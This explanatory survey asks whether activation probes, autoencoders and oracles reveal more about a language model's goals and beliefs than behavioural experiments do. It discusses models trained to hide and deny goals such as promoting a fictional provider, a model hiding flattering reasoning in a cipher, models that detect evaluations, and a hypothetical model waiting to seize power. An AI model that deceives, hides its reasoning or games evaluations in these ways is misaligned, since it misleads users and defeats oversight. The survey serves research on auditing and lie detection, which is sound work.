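# Whether an Agent's Internal Activations Tell Us More Than Its Behaviour

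## Two ways of learning about an agent

A neural network is a program that consists mostly of numbers. A training process adjusts billions of these numbers, a little at a time, until the network does its task well. Because nobody writes the numbers by hand, the people who build a network cannot look up what it has learned or what goals it has, as they could look up a setting in ordinary software. They can investigate in two ways: they can study the network's behaviour by giving it inputs and recording the outputs, or they can study the numbers it computes on the way from input to output.

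Researchers now use both behaviour and activations to ask questions that people used to ask only about humans and animals, such as whether a system believes what it has just told the user, or whether it is pursuing a goal that it won't admit to. Activations seem to be the more direct evidence, but researchers disagree about whether they reveal anything that behaviour could not, partly because they count very different amounts of evidence as "behaviour".

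### From a prompt to an action

Most of these systems are language models, networks that take in text and predict what comes next. gpt-oss-20b is a convenient example because it is small and anyone can download it and inspect its internals. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives its dimensions.

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 201,088. It turns each token into a vector, a list of 2,880 numbers, and passes the vectors through 24 layers. Each layer adjusts the vector at every position, partly by drawing on earlier positions, so the vector at the word "bank" can reflect whether a river or a loan was mentioned before it. These vectors are the *activations*. There is one for each layer and position, which makes 69,120 numbers per token and about 69 million for a prompt of a thousand tokens. Unlike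 the numbers fixed in training, activations are computed anew for every input, so we can only read a model's activations on a particular input.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each of the 201,088 tokens that might come next. Software picks one token at random according to these *output probabilities*, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The user sees only the chosen tokens, so a "yes" that had a probability of 99% looks the same as one that had 60%.

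A model becomes an agent when other software acts on its text. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to write in separate channels, one for reasoning, one for calls to tools and one for the answer to the user. If the model writes a call to a web browser, a program carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. For *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) built about the simplest agent of this kind. They gave gpt-oss-20b a text map of a grid and had it choose one move at a time, up, down, left or right, until it reached a goal square or ran out of moves.

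### Three senses of "behaviour"

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained a model to favour a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs, depending on the system prompt, which is the operator's standing instructions at the start of a conversation. If the prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer, the model steers users who ask about renting computer chips towards Bird Labs, and denies having any such goal when asked. If the prompt identifies the user as a free customer, the model behaves as it did before this training. When asked whether it has a hidden goal of promoting Bird Labs, the model answers no, and so does a second model that never had this training. The question is whether the two models' activations tell us more than their behaviour does.

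Behaviour may mean the *behavioural record*, the outputs that somebody has actually observed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) uses the word this way, to cover observations of a system's decisions in some environment, along with their context and payoffs. If the record is a single denial, activations can obviously tell us more, because a truthful denial and a false one can use the same words. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this with two models that deny the same hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations, told them apart almost perfectly. That is a real result, but a judge who saw only the text would have had to guess.

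An auditor can also go beyond the existing record by running *behavioural experiments*, in which she chooses new inputs and observes what the system does. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on auditing AI systems, lists this among the main advantages of being able to query a system, because the auditor can see how it behaves in situations that may never have arisen. With the Bird Labs model, she could pose as an enterprise customer, ask a hundred questions about renting chips and count the recommendations. That would expose the goal without any activations, but only if she thought to use the enterprise label. If she tested only as a free customer, she would find nothing, however often she repeated the test. Activations have the same limitation, because they also depend on the input. When Hollinsworth and colleagues applied their probe to denials made to free customers,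 it failed to flag them. They suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in that setting. Evidence that activations reveal more than a transcript does not establish that they reveal more than well-chosen behavioural experiments.

The widest sense is *complete input-output behaviour*: what the agent would do on every possible input, including those nobody will ever run. No one can collect this, since there are about 10<sup>53</sup> possible prompts of just ten tokens from the gpt-oss vocabulary. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites the vast number of possible inputs as a reason why auditors cannot fully understand a system from inputs and outputs alone. Complete behaviour is still a useful idealisation. The full table would show the Bird Labs goal, because it includes the enterprise rows. Activations could then add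 no facts about what the model would do, only about how it produces its outputs, since two networks can produce the same outputs by different steps. Whether "it has a goal" or "it is lying" states a fact about how the model produces its outputs is a question for philosophers of mind.

### Models with known secrets

To compare activations with behaviour, researchers need cases where they already know the answer, and they usually make these themselves. A *model organism*, a term borrowed from biology, is a model that researchers have trained to have a known property so that they can test methods on it. The Bird Labs model is one. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 for *AuditBench*, one for each combination of 14 hidden behaviours (such as flattery and secret political loyalties), two ways of instilling the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it. They instilled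 each behaviour with either 3,000 sample conversations that display it, mixed with as many ordinary ones, or 40,000 invented documents that describe the model as having it. The models still often confessed when asked, so the researchers used an automated attacker to extract confessions, had another model rewrite them to remove anything revealing, and trained on the rewritten versions using one of two methods.

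Several of the "hidden" behaviours, including flattery and self-promotion, show up in ordinary replies, and an AI investigator whose only tool was conversation reliably identified them. Even if an agent refuses to confess to flattery, the flattery is still visible in its replies.

Researchers who build a model organism also know more about what it does than about what it believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned to recite it without believing or disbelieving it. The paper surveys seven families of existing model organisms and finds limited evidence that the models hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. If they don't, a lie detector that doesn't flag their claims may be right, but the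 researchers will mark it wrong.

The usual score for a detector is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Suppose three lies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 89%. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

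A high AUROC can overstate how useful a detector is, because using one also requires choosing a threshold above which it raises an alarm. On the two models with the identical denial, the probe of Hollinsworth and colleagues had an AUROC of 99.5%. At their chosen threshold, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 denials were lies, the probe would catch 94 lies and raise 297 false alarms, so about three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. On the free-customer denials, the AUROC was 75%, but with the threshold set to flag 2% of honest answers, the probe also flagged only 2% of those denials, the same share that random flagging would catch.

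### Output probabilities and written reasoning

Output probabilities are one of two kinds of evidence that are hard to classify as internal or behavioural. Casper and colleagues group them with neuron activations as "grey-box" information, which gives a limited view of a system's inner workings. This grouping makes sense as a rule about access, since a company can easily release the text and withhold the probabilities. As evidence, though, the probabilities belong with behaviour, because anyone can estimate them by running the same prompt many times and counting the answers. Arghal and colleagues used this method to estimate how likely their agent was to make each move. They did so because, once the model has written out its reasoning, the probability of its chosen move is close to 1 and is therefore a poor measure of how uncertain the agent was beforehand.

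Still, researchers comparing activations with behaviour have to state whether they used the output probabilities or only the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues followed each denial with the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and measured how much probability the model put on "No" compared with "Yes". The model's answer in the transcript was always "Yes", yet across eight model organisms with hidden goals this simple score reached a median AUROC of 91.3%, against 90.8% for one of their most elaborate probes. A researcher who had compared that probe with the text alone would have credited the activations with information already available in the output probabilities.

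Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text also counts as behaviour. In *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects* (2025), Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, likewise does not count monitoring a model's reasoning as interpretability (the study of a network's internal computation), because it doesn't examine that computation. But a judge who sees the reasoning may have a far easier task than one who doesn't. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to treat its user as female and not to reveal this. When the user asks outright, the model reasons that it knows she is female and should deny it, and then replies that it has no information about her gender. The reasoning reveals the secret, but a judge who can't see it can still test the model by asking it to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into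 French. The model writes *je suis allée*, the form a female speaker uses.

### What a model does and why it does it

Besides distinguishing kinds of evidence, we can distinguish kinds of things we want to find out. Marks calls a property of a network *behavioural* if it concerns inputs and outputs, so that we could discover it by giving the network inputs and observing its outputs. Examples are how often a model flatters its users and whether it claims to know about a particular person. Non-behavioural properties include whether the model actually knows anything about that person and whether it believed a false statement when it made it.

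A model's reason for flattering a user is a non-behavioural property. In one of Marks's examples, a user tells a worn-out pun about atoms, and the model calls it clever. The model's reasoning before the reply is written in a simple letter-swapping cipher. In the decoded text, the model describes the joke as stale and the user as probably wanting validation. A model that sincerely liked the pun could have written the same reply.

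The boundary is blurry, as Marks concedes. Asking a model the same question in many ways can help distinguish a sincere belief from a convenient one. Why a model did something is also often partly a question about its input. If someone suspects that a model praised a poem because the user mentioned being upset, they can delete the mention and run the prompt again. Anthropic does this at scale with a system called CHIVE, which finds unexpected behaviour in transcripts and edits the prompts to see what changes it. CHIVE also writes an explanation of each behaviour, but Anthropic treats only the measured outcomes of the edits as established. These experiments can show which part of the prompt made the difference, but they leave more uncertainty about how the model interpreted that part.

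Marks argues that "If you can behaviorally observe the problem, you can fix the problem." He thinks ordinary training is enough in such cases, and that reading activations is unlikely to do better. He sees a use for internals in predicting behaviour that nobody has been able to elicit. For example, two models might behave identically on every input that anyone can think to test, though one is well-meaning and the other is waiting for a chance to seize power. Feasible experiments cannot distinguish them, even though their complete input-output behaviour differs, since some input would cause the second model to act on its aim.

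### Two claims

One claim is that internal readings add information beyond behaviour. Arghal and colleagues defend this claim for goals, because behaviour can mislead in two ways. An agent that keeps missing a target may lack the skill rather than the goal, and an agent with a bad goal may act well for as long as that serves the goal. It is easy to show that internal readings add to the record of what an agent has done, but whether they add to what feasible experiments on its behaviour could reveal has to be shown case by case.

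The other claim is that all such knowledge rests on behaviour. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers should ground their readings of a model's internal states in tests of behaviour across many contexts. An internal state might be a belief, or it might be mere acceptance, which means treating something as true for the purpose at hand. They argue that telling these apart requires changing the stakes and the evidence and seeing how the model's behaviour changes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, make a related point about testing deception detectors. The tests need examples correctly labelled as deceptive, and labelling them requires working out what the system would have done in other circumstances. They give the example of a dog that whines at the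 door as if it needed to go out, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens doors. One way to find out is to see whether it stops whining when the owner is plainly sceptical.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises both behavioural and internal methods. It argues that behavioural methods rely on definitions of "goal" and "agent" that fail outside toy examples, and that internal methods assume goals are located somewhere in the network where a probe can find them. It suggests instead that goal-directed behaviour may emerge from an agent's interactions with its environment. If so, studying the agent in isolation would not be enough, whether through its behaviour or its activations.

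The two claims can both be true. A probe whose training labels all came from behaviour might still give the right answer about a new denial that no available experiment could settle. The second claim would rule this out only in a stronger form, on which a reading can never provide information that the kind of experiment used to produce its labels could not.

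## What behavioural experiments can establish about goals and beliefs

To judge what activations add to behavioural experiments, we need to know how much the experiments can establish on their own. Researchers have proved exact results about this for idealised agents. In some, behaviour reveals an agent's goals or beliefs almost completely, while in others it reveals almost nothing. The results don't contradict each other, because they allow very different experiments and assumptions.

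### Inferring a goal from actions

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a *reward function*, which gives a number to each state an agent can be in. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an algorithm searches for one that collects as much reward as possible over time. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the policy and tries to infer which reward function the agent is pursuing.

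Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. A reward function qualifies if, in every state, the policy's action leads to at least as much expected future reward as any other action. Usually many functions qualify. The function that gives every state zero reward always does, because it makes all actions equally good. So even knowing everything an agent would do in an environment isn't enough to identify its reward function.

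*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that much of the ambiguity about an agent's rewards goes away if the experimenter can change the environment. Some of the ambiguity that remains is harmless. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so the two lists express the same preferences on different scales. Other ambiguities arise because the agent has been observed in only one environment. In one of the paper's examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square *x*. It may want only *x*, or it may also get a smaller reward from square *y*, which lies on one of the shortest paths. The experimenter can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to *y* when *y* is at most four steps away and *x* is at least eleven, then *y* is worth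 something to it, and the experimenter has a rough idea how much.

An experimenter who can build any environment can recover an agent's whole reward function, apart from the choice of units. She first has the agent choose between pairs of states to find the best and the worst. For every other state, she then offers a choice between staying there for good and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and otherwise to the best. Suppose the agent takes the gamble when α is 0.5 but refuses it when α is 0.75. On a scale from 0 (the worst state) to 1 (the best), the state is then worth between 0.25 and 0.5. Each further gamble halves this interval, and one environment can test all the states at once. With 100 states, about two dozen environments are enough to determine every value to within a thousandth of the scale.

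Behavioural experiments can identify an agent's goal only if the agent wants the same things in every environment, knows how each one works, and chooses perfectly. Even then, they can't rule out that the agent has no preferences, since such an agent might happen to behave like any other. The choice of environments matters too. In simulations with a 10-by-10 maze and a largest reward of 10, the best method that used a single maze got at least one square's reward wrong by more than 5.

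We can infer an agent's goals from imperfect choices if we know how those choices go wrong. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents whose policies are partly random because their objective includes a bonus for unpredictability. They showed that we can work out such an agent's reward function, up to an added constant, from its policies in sufficiently different environments. The randomness helps because how often the agent picks the worse option indicates how much worse it considers that option.

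These proofs also assume that the agent doesn't react to being tested. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the proofs don't apply to an agent that recognises an evaluation and adjusts its behaviour, if the evaluator can run only finitely many tests.

### Goals and irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the observer knows how well the agent chooses. They describe an agent by a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer knows the agent's full policy, which is its complete input-output behaviour, at least in the environment in question, so further observation would teach her nothing.

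Every possible reward function fits any given policy, because for each one we can define a planner that ignores it and outputs the policy anyway. A woman who drinks coffee every morning may like coffee and be good at getting what she likes, but she would behave the same way if she detested it and reliably did the opposite of what would please her, or if she had no preferences and acted from habit.

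Armstrong and Mindermann spend most of the paper arguing that we can't identify an agent's goals by choosing the simplest explanation of its behaviour. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce the policy. But a program that contains the policy needs only a few more lines to express an absurd explanation, such as that the agent wants to do exactly what it does. A sensible account of human values and biases is probably much longer, because it would have to specify details such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, but a second problem doesn't depend on it. If we reverse both the reward function and the planner in any explanation,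 we get another of almost the same length that attributes the opposite goal to the agent and fits its behaviour equally well.

To choose between explanations that fit the same behaviour, we need assumptions about what counts as roughly rational or which goals are likely, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People evidently share some of these, since they often agree that somebody acted against her own interests.

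A reversed explanation predicts exactly what the original does, so choosing the wrong one doesn't matter if we only want to predict the agent, but if we want to give the agent what it wants, we may do the worst possible thing. Activations might help a little. For instance, they might show that a network compares outcomes before it acts, which would be evidence that it isn't acting from blind habit. But to call one component of the network "the goal" and another "the planner", we would still have to assume something about how goals and actions are related.

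### Inferring beliefs when the goal is known

Inverse reinforcement learning usually relies on assumptions about what the agent believes. If an agent is wrong about where the walls are, its route can suggest the wrong goal. Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad. If a dog is near unattended food, we can guess what it wants and use its actions to infer what it believes. With an AI system, we are often unsure of both its desires and its beliefs. Arghal and colleagues try to address this in their grid world by reading the agent's beliefs from its activations and judging its moves against those beliefs.

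Bellot and colleagues instead assume that the goal is known and ask what behaviour reveals about beliefs. They represent the agent's beliefs by a *world model*, which is a structural causal model. It consists of variables, a rule that computes each variable from other variables and hidden factors, and the probabilities of the hidden factors. The model determines both how frequently events occur and what would happen if somebody intervened to set a variable to a certain value, regardless of its usual causes. Bellot and colleagues claim only that such a model can represent the agent's decision-making, not that the agent literally contains one. A *belief* is any probability that follows from the model, such as an 80% chance that a treatment will work. The agent makes the decision with the highest expected utility according to its model.

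The observer has an ideal record of the system's behaviour in some environment, with unlimited data. To connect this record to the system's beliefs, Bellot and colleagues assume *grounding*, meaning that the system's model gives the correct probabilities of what follows each available decision in that environment. This assumption is plausible for a system that learned there by trial and error.

Suppose the environment changes and the observer wants to predict the system's decision. She can rule out a decision if some alternative has a higher expected utility in every world model that fits her data. The system is *weakly predictable* if she can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if she can rule out all but one.

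### The medical example

In Bellot and colleagues' running example, a medical system chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. A patient's blood pressure is coded as 0 or 1, and the outcome is 1 if the treatment works and 0 if it doesn't. There are five equally common types of patient, which nobody can observe.

Next, the hospital considers using the system for patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at 1. The table below shows two world models the system might have, A and B. Each pair of numbers gives the outcome under treatment 0 and then under treatment 1.

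| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Usual outcomes, both models | Pressure held at 1, model A | Pressure held at 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Without the second drug, the two models make the same predictions, and a system with either one would choose treatment 1. With the drug, a system with model A would still choose treatment 1, because it expects treatment 1 to work for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. A system with model B would switch to treatment 0, because it expects treatment 0 to work for 80% and treatment 1 for 40%. The record fits both models, so we can't use it to predict which treatment the system would choose with the drug.

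The record still limits what the system's expected utilities can be. The drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure is 1 anyway. Treatment 1 works for both types, which together make up 40% of patients. For the other 60%, the record contains no information about treatment 1 at a blood pressure of 1, so the system might believe that it works for anywhere from none to all of them. The system's expected utility for treatment 1 is therefore between 0.4 and 1. Treatment 0 works for type 4 but not type 1, so the expected utility of treatment 0 is between 0.2 and 0.8.

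Bellot and colleagues call the difference between two expected utilities the *preference gap*. The gap in favour of treatment 1 can be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, as in model B. The gap in favour of treatment 0 is −0.6 in model A, but it can be as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 in a model where treatment 1 works for everyone whose blood pressure the drug changes and treatment 0 works for none of them. Both lower limits are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

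The general theorem also covers predictions about a subgroup of patients. Suppose an intervention sets a variable *Z* to the value *z*, and we want to predict the decision for people in context *c*. For each decision *d*, the record supplies three numbers:

- *q*, the share of cases in which *Z* already equals *z* and the context is *c*
- *r*, the share of cases in which *Z* has some other value
- *m*, the average outcome, between 0 and 1, in the cases counted in *q*

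After the intervention, the system's expected utility for *d* must lie between these limits:

Low(*d*) = *mq* / (*q* + *r*)

High(*d*) = (*mq* + *r*) / (*q* + *r*)

The observer can rule out a decision *d\** if and only if Low(*d*) is greater than High(*d\**) for some other decision *d*. Whenever this condition fails, two models that fit the record imply different best decisions, so no other analysis of the same record could do better. In the medical example, there is no subgroup, so *q* + *r* = 1 and the limits are the ones we just found.

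The uncertainty depends mostly on *r*, the share of cases in which the record doesn't show what the intervention would do. If more than two-thirds of patients already had a blood pressure of 1, with the same success rates among them, we could rule out treatment 0.

### The missing experiment

The observer could settle the question by giving the system some patients who take the second drug and watching which treatment it picks. The theorem limits only what she can infer from the record she already has. Bellot and colleagues prove a version with tighter bounds for systems grounded in several environments.

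Some experiments are too dangerous to run. Being specific about the change also helps. Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the system learns only that something about patients' blood pressure will be different, and the observer doesn't know how the system will interpret this, she can't rule out any decision, however much data she has. Learning a little more may not be enough. If both the system and the observer know that 90% of the new patients have a blood pressure of 1, compared with 40% before, the lower limits on the two preference gaps are still −0.55 and −1.

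The observer must also know what the system is trying to achieve, because these theorems assume its goals in order to infer its beliefs from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning does the reverse, assuming beliefs to infer goals. Suppose the system has learned to pursue a stand-in for the real outcome, and the observer knows only that the stand-in counts at least 90% of successful treatments as successes. Then the guaranteed limits in the original example fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.64 and −0.82. If she knows nothing about how the stand-in relates to the real outcome, both fall to −1, and the record is useless for this purpose.

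### Beliefs about what would have happened

Some beliefs concern events that never took place. Bellot and colleagues consider whether a system believes its decisions are fair, meaning that people in one group would have done equally well under the same decision had they belonged to another. Suppose the group's average outcome is *m*. The record of the system's behaviour is compatible with any average from 0 to 1 had they belonged to the other group, so the difference lies between −*m* and 1 − *m*. That range always includes zero, so the record can never show that the system "intends" to be unfair. Nor can it show that the system is close to fair, because the range always has a width of 1.

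If blood pressure is the attribute that divides the groups, an experiment can also show how patients with a blood pressure of 0 would have done with a blood pressure of 1. Suppose the second drug holds everyone's pressure at 1, and treatment 1 then works for 80% of patients, as in model A. The 40% whose pressure would have been 1 without the drug all do well. The other successes must come from the remaining 60%, so the treatment works for two-thirds of them. In model B, the same subtraction shows that the treatment works for none of them. If the system is also grounded in the new environment, we know what it believes about these outcomes. The method works for any attribute with two values, provided that changing the attribute leaves the context alone. It can't be used for a patient's race, because an experimenter can change only what the patient's file says, and that shows how the system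 responds to files.

Harm is more difficult. Bellot and colleagues count a decision as harming a person if she would have been better off under some default decision. In the usual environment, treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%. Switching to treatment 1 could harm nobody, if everyone who does well on treatment 0 would also do well on treatment 1, or it could harm 40%, if the two groups don't overlap. If the default works with probability *p*<sub>0</sub> and the new decision with probability *p*<sub>1</sub>, the harm is at least *p*<sub>0</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *p*<sub>0</sub> and 1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>. These limits follow from the paper's definition of harm, but the formula printed in its theorem instead gives the limits for the proportion of patients who would do well under both decisions.

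No experiment on patients can fully determine how many of them a treatment harms, since nobody can give the same patient both treatments in the same circumstances. Two systems could therefore agree about the success rate of every treatment in every environment and still disagree about harm. If both only maximise the average outcome, they will always choose the same treatments despite this disagreement.

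If the agent is a language model, we could also ask it about its goals and beliefs. This is still a behavioural experiment, since the question is an input and the answer is an output. Bellot and colleagues leave this evidence out because we may not be able to trust that what a system says matches what it will do. We can check a system's prediction about which treatment it would choose by letting it choose, but we have no comparable check for a belief about harm that doesn't affect its choices. We can rephrase the question, or instruct the system to minimise harm and see what it does, but these tests may show only how it responds to talk of harm. Smith and colleagues allow that there may be no "ground truth" about which of several similar beliefs a system really has. That would not surprise interpretationists, who tie having a belief to being well described as having it.

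### Recovering a world model by setting goals

An experimenter can also keep the environment fixed and change the agent's goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, its policy reveals how its environment works. The result applies to agents that take a goal as an input, as a language model takes an instruction, and that can fully observe the environment's state. The environment must have finitely many states, all reachable from one another.

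The experiments work like bets. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on some unknown share of pushes and then swings shut again. The robot can press either a red or a blue button before pushing the door 100 times. If it presses red, it succeeds if the door opens at most 60 times. If it presses blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than 60 times. The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so a competent robot presses the button for the likelier result. We repeat this with other thresholds. If the robot prefers blue up to a threshold of 69 and red from 70 onwards, then the door opens on about 70% of pushes. We only need to see which button the robot presses, so it never has to push the door.

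The theorem gives the accuracy of this method. Let *P* be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. Let *n* be the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and let δ measure its incompetence, so that its chance of achieving any such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The error in the estimate of *P* is then at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

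If *P* is 0.5 and the agent is guaranteed only half the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.1 with goals of up to 101 steps and at most 0.01 with goals of up to 10,001 steps. We can learn nothing this way from an agent whose goals concern only the next state, even if it achieves them perfectly.

The method seems to work even for agents that don't meet the theorem's assumptions. Richens and colleagues tested it on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing, but the average error was still low and fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

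Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that can't see everything and to agents that act partly at random. The theorem applies to random agents only if they achieve more than half the best possible success rate. This condition is needed because, in the door example, a robot that picks a button by tossing a coin always gets at least half the best possible chance of success, yet we can learn nothing about the door from its choices.

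This result is much more optimistic than the one about the medical system, mainly because Richens and colleagues let the experimenter set many goals, while the observer of the medical system only has a record of it pursuing one. But new goals would not have been enough in the medical example, because models A and B make the same predictions about everything that follows from either treatment in the usual environment. Any goal that concerns only treatments, blood pressure and outcomes there would lead to the same behaviour under either model. To tell the models apart, the experimenter has to change the environment or let the system prescribe the second drug itself. Richens and colleagues point out more generally that adapting to new environments requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

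The theorem also does not quite show what the agent believes. It recovers the true probabilities, since an agent without that information could not have done so well. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. To recover the agent's own view of the world, instead of assuming that it succeeds, they assume that it acts nearly optimally according to its own model. The same procedure then returns that model, whether or not it is accurate. The experimenter must still assume that the agent is pursuing the goal she gave it, which would be false of an agent that secretly favours Bird Labs.

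Behavioural experiments can also underestimate what an agent knows, because an agent may know a great deal about its environment but plan badly. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss such knowledge, and that a probe on the agent's activations might find it.

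## How a property is read from activations, and when the reading adds information

A probe is the usual tool for finding knowledge in an agent's activations. Larger tools can answer questions about activations in plain English, but the more a tool can do, the harder it is to tell whether an answer came from the model or from the tool.

### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose we want a probe that separates lies from honest answers in gpt-oss-20b. We collect a few thousand replies, run the model on each conversation and save its activations at one layer, often near the middle. Each token has its own vector of 2,880 numbers. To get a single vector *h* for each reply, we could take the vector at its last token or average the vectors over all its tokens.

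Each reply also needs a label, 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest answer. In the data for *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply counts as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. The label therefore comes from the model's instructions and behaviour, not from its activations.

The simplest probe is a logistic regression. It has one weight for each number in *h*, plus a constant *b*, and it computes

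P(lie) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*s*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>).

To compute *w* · *h*, we multiply each number in *h* by its weight and add the results. We then add the constant, and the function σ turns the total into a probability. For example, if activations had only two numbers, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5, the activation (1, 0.5) would have a total of 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, which σ turns into about 73%.

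To find good weights, we start with arbitrary ones and adjust them to reduce a penalty called the cross-entropy. For each example, the penalty is −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability the probe gave the correct label. It is 0.15 if that probability was 90%, 1 if it was 50% and 3.3 if it was 10%, so a confident mistake gets a large penalty. Training changes only the probe's 2,881 numbers, not the language model.

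Finally, we test the probe on examples that we didn't use for fitting, which should differ from the training data in the ways that real use will. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes suit this task because Gemini computes the activations anyway, so running a probe takes almost no extra computation. But probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Lie detectors need a similar test, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* also scores each probe on other types of lie, to see whether it detects lying in general or only the type in its training data.

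*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight linear probes and finds that they differ most in their training data. One uses every token of a factual answer except the last five, while another uses only the final token of each of 129,776 answers.

### More powerful tools

A linear probe cannot detect some patterns. Suppose two numbers in the activation are each 0 or 1, and a property holds when exactly one of them is 1. No choice of weights puts (0, 1) and (1, 0) on one side of a threshold and (0, 0) and (1, 1) on the other. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with at least one hidden layer between its input and output, can separate the two groups.

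Averaging over tokens causes a different problem, because one harmful sentence in a long document barely changes the average. An *attention probe* instead uses the activations at every position to compute how much weight each position should get. Kramár and colleagues found that such probes raised too many false alarms on long prompts, and had more success with a design that uses only the highest-scoring positions. Each of these probes still outputs a single number for one property, which we have to choose in advance.

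A *sparse autoencoder*, which requires no such choice, takes in one activation and outputs a short list of "features" with a strength for each, drawn from a dictionary that may contain many thousands. Training builds the dictionary by rewarding the autoencoder for reconstructing the activation as a weighted sum of features and for using few features at a time. Nobody supplies labels, so a person or another model has to work out what each feature means, typically by looking at the texts where it is strongest.

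An *activation oracle* takes in activations and a question about them, and answers in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made oracles by further training language models, usually copies of the model under study. The question comes with a row of placeholder tokens, one for each activation. Software rescales the activations to match the oracle's own and adds them at those positions. The oracle trained on about a million examples with known answers. Some examples required it to answer questions about a system prompt it couldn't see, and others to classify a text or predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. The researchers then asked it about things that were never in its training, such as a secret word that a model hints at but won't say.

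A *natural-language autoencoder* describes an activation in words without needing a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together. One turns an activation into text, and the other reconstructs the activation from the text alone. The smaller the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction, the higher the reward for the text. The descriptions were nonsense at first, so the researchers added an initial stage that trained both models on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. After this stage, the reconstructions accounted for 30–40% of the variation in the activations, and further training raised the figure to 60–80%.

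This reward does not require the description to be true. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked four natural-language autoencoders released by Anthropic. Between 76% and 93% of the assertions in the autoencoders' descriptions had no support in the source text or contradicted it. Yet a reader model that saw only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. In one case, the source gave the real name of a performer called Jonn Hart, and the description gave several invented names instead. The description still conveyed that the text was revealing someone's real name, which helps to reconstruct the activation. These checks cover only what a description says about the text. A statement about what the model is thinking could be true without support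 in the text, and is much harder to check.

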